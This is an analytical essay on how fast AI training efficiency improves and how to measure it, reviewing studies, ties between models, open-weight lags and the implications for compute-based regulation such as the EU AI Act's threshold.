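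Shorter gaps between releases give even stranger results. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold difference were one month's progress, the annual efficiency gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. But the two companies had different training recipes all along, and the release dates don't show when either developed its methods.

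Small errors in the scores also cause large errors in the compute estimate. If ten times the compute adds s points to a score, an error of e points changes the estimated compute by a factor of 10^(e/s). With s = 10 and e = 4, the factor is 2.5, so an apparent tenfold saving could be fourfold or 25-fold. If the saving occurred over 4.3 months, the same error changes the estimated annual rate of efficiency gain by a factor of 13.

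The size of s depends on how close the models are to the ceiling. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson analysed 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. At that rate, overestimating a score by four percentage points changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.6 when the true score is 50% and by a factor of 5 when it is 90%.

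Pairs of models released years apart are more useful, because the error spreads over a longer period. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and did much better on MMLU. Epoch AI converted the difference in scores into compute, using the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and estimated an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, or roughly 30- to 3,000-fold over the five years. A factor of 2.5 in compute would change this annual rate by only 20%. But newer models have usually had more practice at multiple-choice questions, which would make the gain look larger than it is.

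Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, a single pair of models would be weak evidence about efficiency gains across the field, because individual models vary so much in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times less compute than those at the 10th to get the same score. If the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, two such models picked at random will differ in efficiency at least tenfold about a quarter of the time. So a tenfold difference between R1 and o1 need not reflect any progress in the months between them.

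### Controlled training runs

The most direct way to measure a gain is to train models with both recipes. Researchers train models of several sizes with the older recipe and plot a curve of loss against compute. Then they make one change, train again, and use the curve to find how much compute the older recipe would need to reach the same loss. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* did this with a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion.

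Because the researchers hold everything constant except the change, they know what caused the difference. But they can rarely afford to train large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) used experiments of 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP, where the gains came to about 2.2-fold a year. This assumes that the curves keep their shape across five powers of ten, and some methods save more compute at larger scales.

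The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, provides similar evidence. Programmers compete to train a model like the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The training data and approximate model size stay the same, so the records reflect better methods. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) used AI models to help estimate the number of operations behind each record, and found that nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, not from running the chips more efficiently.

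The total gain was about 30-fold. Gundlach spreads it over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives 1.6-fold a year. Spreading it over the contest's two years would give more than fivefold a year. That rate is probably too high, since contestants could use ideas from the preceding five years, but the lower one would be too low if the contest's starting recipe was already better than OpenAI's in 2019. Contestants also tune their methods to this one target, and some of their tricks won't work on larger models.

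### Tracing the least compute for a fixed capability

Outsiders can also estimate progress from published models, without training any. They choose a score and find the first model to reach it, then each later model that reaches it with less compute than any before. They plot the logarithm of compute against release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the annual gain.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models released from 2023 to 2025. He took the scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and most of the compute figures from Epoch AI. Some of his results are below:

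| Index score reached | Models on the line | Period | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2-fold |

The median efficiency gain over twelve score levels was 16-fold a year. Scher also averaged the slopes, using weights he chose himself, and got 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. The median is the better summary, because the average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45. Without that line, the weighted average is about 25-fold.

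The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed that score with much less estimated compute. A critic argued that Scher's result came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. For one score level, Scher forecast a 20-fold reduction in compute over the following year, and the critic forecast about 13-fold.

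The method has other weaknesses that mostly push the estimate upwards. It uses the model with the lowest compute at each score level, so an underestimated compute figure can set the trend. Scher's early versions gave rates as high as 200-fold until he corrected a few such figures. His data also lack weak models from before 2023. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, therefore starts the lines for scores of 5, 10 and 15, although a developer could have reached those scores with far less compute. Recent models also have an advantage on the index because several of its tests involve using tools, which developers of older models didn't train for.

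The choice of threshold matters in other fields too. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60% of a set of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, an efficiency gain of about 3-fold per year. For 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, a gain of about 250,000-fold per year.

Scher calls his result "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. A developer that is catching up can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's outputs. Frontier progress is instead the increase in the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute as methods improve. A tie between an older leader and a newer follower is evidence about catch-up progress.

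### Fitting a statistical model

Researchers can fit one equation to compute, date and performance for many models, instead of drawing a separate line for each score. They then count any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the economic growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of progress.

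*Algorithmic progress in language models* is the standard historical example. It covers about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and measures their loss on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. Its preferred equation is, in slightly simplified notation,

L = A / (N e^(aY))^α + B / (D e^(bY))^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data and Y is the date in years. The constants a and b are the rates at which developers get better at using parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to 2.7-fold a year and an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

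That interval assumes the equation is right. The researchers tried about 90 versions, and the ten that predicted best gave a combined interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 256- to 1.6-fold a year. Compute grew and methods improved over the same period, so their effects are hard to separate.

Ho and colleagues tried to get around this in their 2025 study by estimating the effect of compute separately. They used the capability scale they had built from 38 benchmarks and worked in two steps:

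1. They took three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the recipe is the same and only compute varies, so the slope k in *capability = k × ln(compute) + b* shows what compute does on its own. The average was k = 0.168.
2. They used that slope to calculate b, the quality of the recipe, for each model at the frontier. It rose by 0.297 a year.

The annual gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold. The result depends on which model family the slope comes from. Llama gives 5-fold, Llama 2 gives 4-fold, and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Together, their 95% intervals run from 1 to 50. The researchers couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was different. Each family has only four models.

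*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the same idea to time horizons. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454. Across the field, it doubled about every seven months, or grew by 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. Effective compute must then have grown by 1.19 / 0.454 = 2.62 a year. If actual training compute grew fourfold a year (1.39 in logarithms), better methods contributed the remaining 1.23, or 3.4-fold a year. The paper's own fit gives 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. With an exponent of 0.35, the calculation above would give 7.5-fold.

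### When laboratories differ in quality

The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after learning how good their methods are.

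Suppose laboratories with better methods stop scaling early because they are already ahead. The largest datasets then tend to belong to laboratories with worse methods, so extra data seems to help less than it really does. The estimated rate of progress over time is then too high, because it includes improvements that came from data. If the best laboratories also use the most data, the estimate is too low. In Whitfill's simulations, with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of −0.5 between the quality of a laboratory's methods and the amount of data it used gave an estimate of 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 gave 16.5%.

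Whitfill also roughly estimates the bias. In controlled experiments, the part of the loss due to limited data is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.37, but the 2024 study's fitted exponent is about 0.04. If the experiments are right, the study overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. The correction applies to the growth rate (the logarithm of the gain), so a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 13% a year.

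The ninefold figure is probably too high. The experiments measure how fast loss falls towards a floor, while the 2024 study's preferred equation has no floor and describes the whole loss, which falls more slowly. Omitting the floor would lower the exponent even without any selection. The 2024 study reports that including a floor barely changed its halving time.

Mertens and colleagues provide a partial test, because their equation gives each major developer its own level of efficiency:

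log-odds of a correct answer = β × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The estimated differences between developers were large. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft 60.5 times. The period effect, which measures progress that developers shared, was a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency between models from around early 2023 and models from around late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year between the midpoints of the two periods. This estimate is close to several that ignore developers, so lasting differences between companies may not distort those estimates much. But a developer effect can't correct for a company that changes its compute budget from one model to the next according to how well its latest methods work.

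### What the estimates add up to

| Study | What it measures | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Operations for a fixed loss, with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2–37 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | 3.5-fold | – |
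| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| Scher | Least compute for an index score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) | 2–30,000 across score levels |

Some of these ranges are 95% intervals, while Scher's is the spread of his separate lines. Epoch AI also gives a wider interval of 1.5- to 64-fold for the 2024 study, after updating the data.

Most of these studies miss much of the gain from post-training, because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the gain from reasoning training separately, and found that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA, MATH and a mock AIME. The estimate requires only the slope of score against compute, so it works even though nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-4o's compute. But some of the tenfold gain comes from extra inference compute, because o1 writes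 much longer answers. Reasoning training was also a one-time change, so the tenfold gain can't be treated as an annual rate.

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 study, gave his overall judgement in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He estimated that progress, including post-training, was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2-fold and 50-fold. He added that his answer might change from day to day.

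Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four sources and got a newer, lower estimate of 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It isn't directly comparable, because the source he relied on most measures savings in running models, not in training them. He used the figure to work out whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own progress, and this rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in his answer.

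The disagreement matters for laws that regulate models by training compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites efficiency gains of 2- to 6-fold a year from a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites 3- to 60-fold. Suppose a law regulates models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency doubled each year, a developer could reach the same capability with about 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. If it rose 60-fold each year, 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would be enough, several thousand times less than the original GPT-3 used.

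These rates give a baseline for judging a particular tie. Over the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1, a laboratory that kept pace with the field would have reduced the compute it needed 1.4-fold at the 2024 study's rate, 2.3-fold at Ho's rate and 2.7-fold at Scher's median. If R1 took a tenth of o1's compute, most of the reduction needs another explanation, such as unusually good methods at DeepSeek, the use of other models' outputs or inefficient training at OpenAI. If it took two-fifths, the highest share that the compute estimates allow, ordinary progress could account for nearly all of the reduction.

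### Better algorithms, better data or better preparation

A tenfold gain each year would compound to a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are. He thinks better data accounts for most of the gain, although he also takes seriously the idea that a few innovations save more compute as models grow.

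Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who says he has never trained a language model, goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), estimating that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes both the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. He thinks the 2024 study's much faster rate mostly reflects the growing benefit of those two changes as developers used more compute.

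Byrnes also disputes a figure from Amodei, who guessed in his essay on export controls that methods were improving about fourfold a year, which would come to 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Training becomes 1.5 times as efficient, but a compute figure based on operations performed already includes that gain. A commenter replied that Amodei meant the current rate, not the average over seven years. Amodei's essay cites a lower rate, 1.68-fold a year, from 2020. Byrnes still thinks the essay implies at least 3,000-fold in total.

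As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of the following factors:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
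| More efficient use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. But Byrnes chose the factors to show that his account could fit the total, and other ways of dividing the total would fit equally well.

Commenters objected that Byrnes had relied on experiments that tested only a few techniques. One listed more than a dozen others from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, including Muon, a method for adjusting parameters during training that the commenter credited with a twofold gain by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* covered only innovations up to mid-2023, according to a reply from one of its researchers. Byrnes raised his estimate of the gain from learning algorithms to tenfold; it had been three- to fivefold.

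Another commenter questioned whether anyone can separate the gains from data and algorithms. Reinforcement learning made it worthwhile to write large collections of problems with checkable answers, which would have been of little use for training before. Suppose a new algorithm alone cuts the compute needed 3-fold, new data alone cuts it 2-fold, and the two together cut it 20-fold. There is no single correct way to divide the credit, because the split depends on which came first. If the data came first, it gets credit for 2-fold and the algorithm for 10-fold, but if the algorithm came first, it gets credit for 3-fold and the data for nearly 7-fold.

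Gundlach found a similar problem in attempts to reproduce GPT-2. Karpathy matched the largest version's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, with fewer than 30 billion tokens from a collection of educational web pages. OpenAI had used about 100 billion, which makes the newer data seem three to four times as efficient, but it had trained repeatedly on the same small dataset, which wastes compute however good the text is. Gundlach concludes that much of the gain came from using data better, and guesses that higher quality alone gave a two- to fourfold gain. Adding all the data-related gains to those from the speedrun raises his estimate of the annual efficiency gain from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold.

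An older model can also be more efficient than newer ones. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, used about a tenth of the compute to reach the same HellaSwag scores as two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. The commenter presented this as evidence for better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, and that DeepMind might also have had better private methods. Either way, the comparison supports Whitfill's point that a model's date is a poor guide to the quality of its training recipe.

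Preparation for benchmarks could also account for part of the gain. It should matter less for the 2024 study and the speedrun, which measure loss on ordinary text, than for studies that use benchmark scores. The benchmark-based estimates in the table are higher, but they also cover later years and include some post-training, so the difference doesn't show how much preparation contributes.

The results of Mertens and colleagues show clearer signs of benchmark preparation. When they replaced MMLU-Pro with MATH Level 5, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. Preparation may also account for part of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage over small developers. Its Phi models, trained largely on synthetic text, scored lower on GSM1k's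 new problems than on GSM8K, but they still did well for their size, so preparation can't explain the whole advantage.

Epoch AI's newsletter makes only a small allowance for preparation, on the grounds that models carry some skill over to other tasks. A larger allowance seems right for MMLU and GSM8K, where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that equal preparation removed most of the newer models' lead over older models trained with equal compute.

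## Whether efficiency gains replace large compute

A tie between two models can show catch-up progress, in which developers reach an existing capability with less compute. It is not direct evidence that developers can reach new capabilities without using more compute, which people may also mean when they say that efficiency gains make large compute less necessary.

Most methods that make training more efficient work for every developer, so they don't close the gap between developers with different amounts of compute. Suppose a new method makes training four times as efficient. A developer with 10²⁴ FLOP can then match a model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the older method. But a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP can use the new method too, and still has ten times as much effective compute. To close that gap through efficiency, the smaller developer would need a tenfold gain that its rival couldn't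 use.

Developers sometimes achieve new capabilities without a much larger training run. OpenAI probably used at most 30% more training compute for o1 than for GPT-4o, and very likely used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. So a better method can replace additional compute at the frontier, at least for one generation of models. These comparisons don't show whether the same method would have produced an even better model with more compute. Testing that requires training one recipe with different amounts of compute. Krajewski and colleagues did this at Apple and found that accuracy kept rising as compute grew.

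### Gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared transformers of many sizes with LSTMs of many sizes, and found that the transformer's compute saving grows with scale. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

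The gain grows because the two curves of loss against compute have different slopes. The researchers fitted a scaling law with a floor of 1.9 to each kind of network:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The exponent α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with C. The gain is the ratio of the two, so it grows as C^0.39, and ten times the compute multiplies it by about 2.4. The fitted curves give roughly these values:

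| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ (extrapolated) | About the same |
| 10¹⁵ | 7.9 times as much |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 29 times as much |
| 10²² (extrapolated) | Over 3,000 times as much |

Someone who compared the two designs only at 10¹³ FLOP would see a tie and have no reason to prefer the transformer. Small runs can also favor a technique that would hurt larger ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a paper claiming that filtering low-quality text out of the training data helps small runs but does harm once a developer has enough compute.

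The other large scale-dependent change was the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. According to the formula in *On the Origin*, the correction saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but it cuts the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 46-fold at 10²⁵. The size of this gain is uncertain. For Google's PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula gives a gain of about 26-fold, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* calculated a fourfold gain. In both papers, the gain grows with scale.

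The paper estimates that all the innovations it covers had made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023, at that year's compute frontier of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes account for a factor of 1,309, or 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The smaller improvements added much less together than their separate results suggest. When the researchers measured four of them one at a time, the combined product of the gains was 3.55, but undoing all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33.

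Extrapolating this far turns small errors in the slopes into large errors in the total. When the researchers changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% up or down, holding the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTM's slope may also be too shallow. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

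If the result is roughly right, some of what people call algorithmic progress is really growth in compute. According to the paper, if a developer trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency would appear to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers, even though the algorithm had not changed.

Forethought, a research organisation, used figures from an earlier version of the paper to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute kept growing. For a developer whose compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers. Forethought also thinks the paper understates the role of scale. The paper counts mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain,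 but two other studies found gains that grow with compute, one reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Nobody has measured reasoning training in the same way. Forethought expects it to work better at large scale, because a model has to solve some problems before a developer can reward it, and because small models stop improving sooner. If that is right, a developer that finds a better way to train reasoning has more reason to buy compute, because the method helps more in a large run.

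### Labs with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. A gap of that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A smaller lab could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each route helps the smaller lab catch up only to the extent that it helps that lab more than it helps the leader.

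Epoch AI thinks the leading labs are more likely to invent new methods faster than labs with less compute. Testing a new method takes compute, and methods that work better at larger scale may look unimpressive in the small experiments that a small lab can afford. The leading labs also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Companies with plenty of compute developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The argument for small labs is that scarcity forces them to look for savings. They can also gamble on unusual designs with less money at stake, since a failed run ten times as large costs ten times as much. DeepSeek, for example, has produced several widely admired methods.

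Developers can copy each other's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's system used about half the compute and scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1. But even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Leading labs can also copy, most easily from labs that publish their methods and weights.

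Training on a stronger model's outputs is the most promising way for a smaller lab to make up for having less compute, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that this reduces the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold. A leader can keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers, and the smaller lab will probably still need to do its own reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error.

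Epoch AI concludes, from limited evidence, that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up the difference, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning training could change that. The estimate for distillation is especially important because a twofold saving from copying and a fivefold saving from distillation would together close the tenfold gap if the leader gained nothing in return. The gap could also widen even if the compute ratio stayed the same, because companies with more compute can run more copies of their best models to speed up their research.

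In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) make the opposing case. They divided recent language models into three eras, gave each era its own set of benchmarks, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's first leading closed model. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to pass OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on their benchmarks, about 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo's release. In the reasoning era, an updated R1 caught up after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The time roughly halved with each era, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues expect every advance to leak out eventually.

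The trend rests on only three eras, and the result depends on the starting model. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, for example. The earliest case also has little to do with scarce compute, since Llama 3.1 405B used more training compute than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Most importantly, the trend describes how fast other developers match an existing capability. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had already released stronger models. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks.

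### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models currently lag the closed frontier range from about three to eight months. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or eight points, on its general index. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag on this measure has not been halving.

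Epoch AI's method favors open-weight models. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. An open-weight model can therefore count as having caught up while its score is still a little lower. Requiring it to score strictly higher raises the average lag to six months. Public benchmarks may also make the lag look shorter. *How far behind are open models*, the audit of 17 benchmarks, found a gap almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones.

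In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index, from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a lag measured at release will usually look smaller than an average over time.

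Raschka's figures also show that compute alone doesn't determine the lag. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi, although Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres.

The lag is longer in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led open-weight models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. Closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months.

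Britain's AI Security Institute found a slightly shorter cybersecurity lag in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the tasks and nearly seven months earlier on the networks. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. But closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and the institute warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match it.

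None of these lags is a compute ratio. Suppose leading developers use four times as much training compute each year and their methods become three times as efficient. Their effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and a lab that is four months behind has less effective compute by a factor of

12^(4/12) ≈ 2.3

A 2.3-fold gap in effective compute could mean that a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute but methods 4.4 times as efficient, or that it has equal compute and methods 2.3 times less efficient. How many months behind this puts the lab also depends on how fast effective compute grows at the frontier. If it grew only twofold a year, the lag would be 14 months.

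The time by which one model lags another is only loosely connected to the ratio of their training compute. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on the general index, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150, and Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, scored 147. The lags are similar, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 about 86 times as much. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for the two ratios to be equal.

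Measuring a developer's lead by release dates adds another error. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. A developer that delays a release for safety tests, or keeps its best model for its own use, will seem less far ahead than it is.

### Rules based on training compute

Efficiency gains also affect laws that use training compute to decide which models need oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have extra duties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Andrš (2026) explains in *You Don't Have to Sell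 It to Be Bound by It* that a company can't necessarily avoid the rules by keeping a model to itself.

Models well below the threshold now outperform models that were above it. Epoch AI's data include these examples:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
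| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |

Kimi K2.5 was trained with about a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher, almost as high as GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 is not far below the threshold, and would be above it if its compute had been underestimated by a factor of 1.7. The other two open-weight models are further below it.

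Models trained below a fixed compute threshold will probably gain narrow skills with checkable answers first, because those skills need the least compute to reproduce. VibeThinker-3B's AIME score is an example. Broad factual knowledge should take longer, judging by how much worse small distilled models do on GPQA Diamond. The longer lags in cybersecurity suggest that hacking skills also take longer than general ability, though a lag measures time, not compute.

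How much efficiency gains matter for a compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If lawmakers want to identify the most capable models at any given time, a fixed threshold still works as long as those models need compute above it, though it will also cover more and more ordinary models. If they want to keep a particular dangerous capability under permanent supervision, a fixed threshold will fail once someone can reach that capability with compute below it.

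The AI Act partly accounts for algorithmic improvements by letting the Commission change the compute threshold and classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute was below the threshold. Compute remains useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

*The Closing Window* defends a much stricter use of thresholds, an international ban on training runs above a set size. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments could lower the limit as methods improve, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. He accepts that regulating compute would probably become impossible if anyone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. It is also much easier to prevent the training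 of such a model than to control it afterwards, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Once a developer has published the weights, other people can use the model without a large training run of their own.

Forethought argues that scale-dependent efficiency gains make a cap on training runs more effective than its supporters assume. One proposed agreement would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If much of that fall came from developers moving to larger runs, a cap would slow it, and governments would have less need to restrict research. Forethought also doubts that governments could let compute grow while holding algorithms back, because larger experiments would make good methods easier to notice.

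The argument for a cap is weaker than the difference between 7 and 13 months suggests. Forethought calculated the slower rate for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the proposed cap is a million times higher. The fitted curves imply that at 10²⁴ FLOP, replacing LSTMs with modern transformers cuts the compute needed nearly 20,000-fold, so a cap at that level would have left room for a larger gain than developers had obtained by 2023. A cap would stop the growth in savings that comes from applying known methods to larger runs, but a new method could still work at the permitted size. It is unknown whether researchers would find one without larger experiments.
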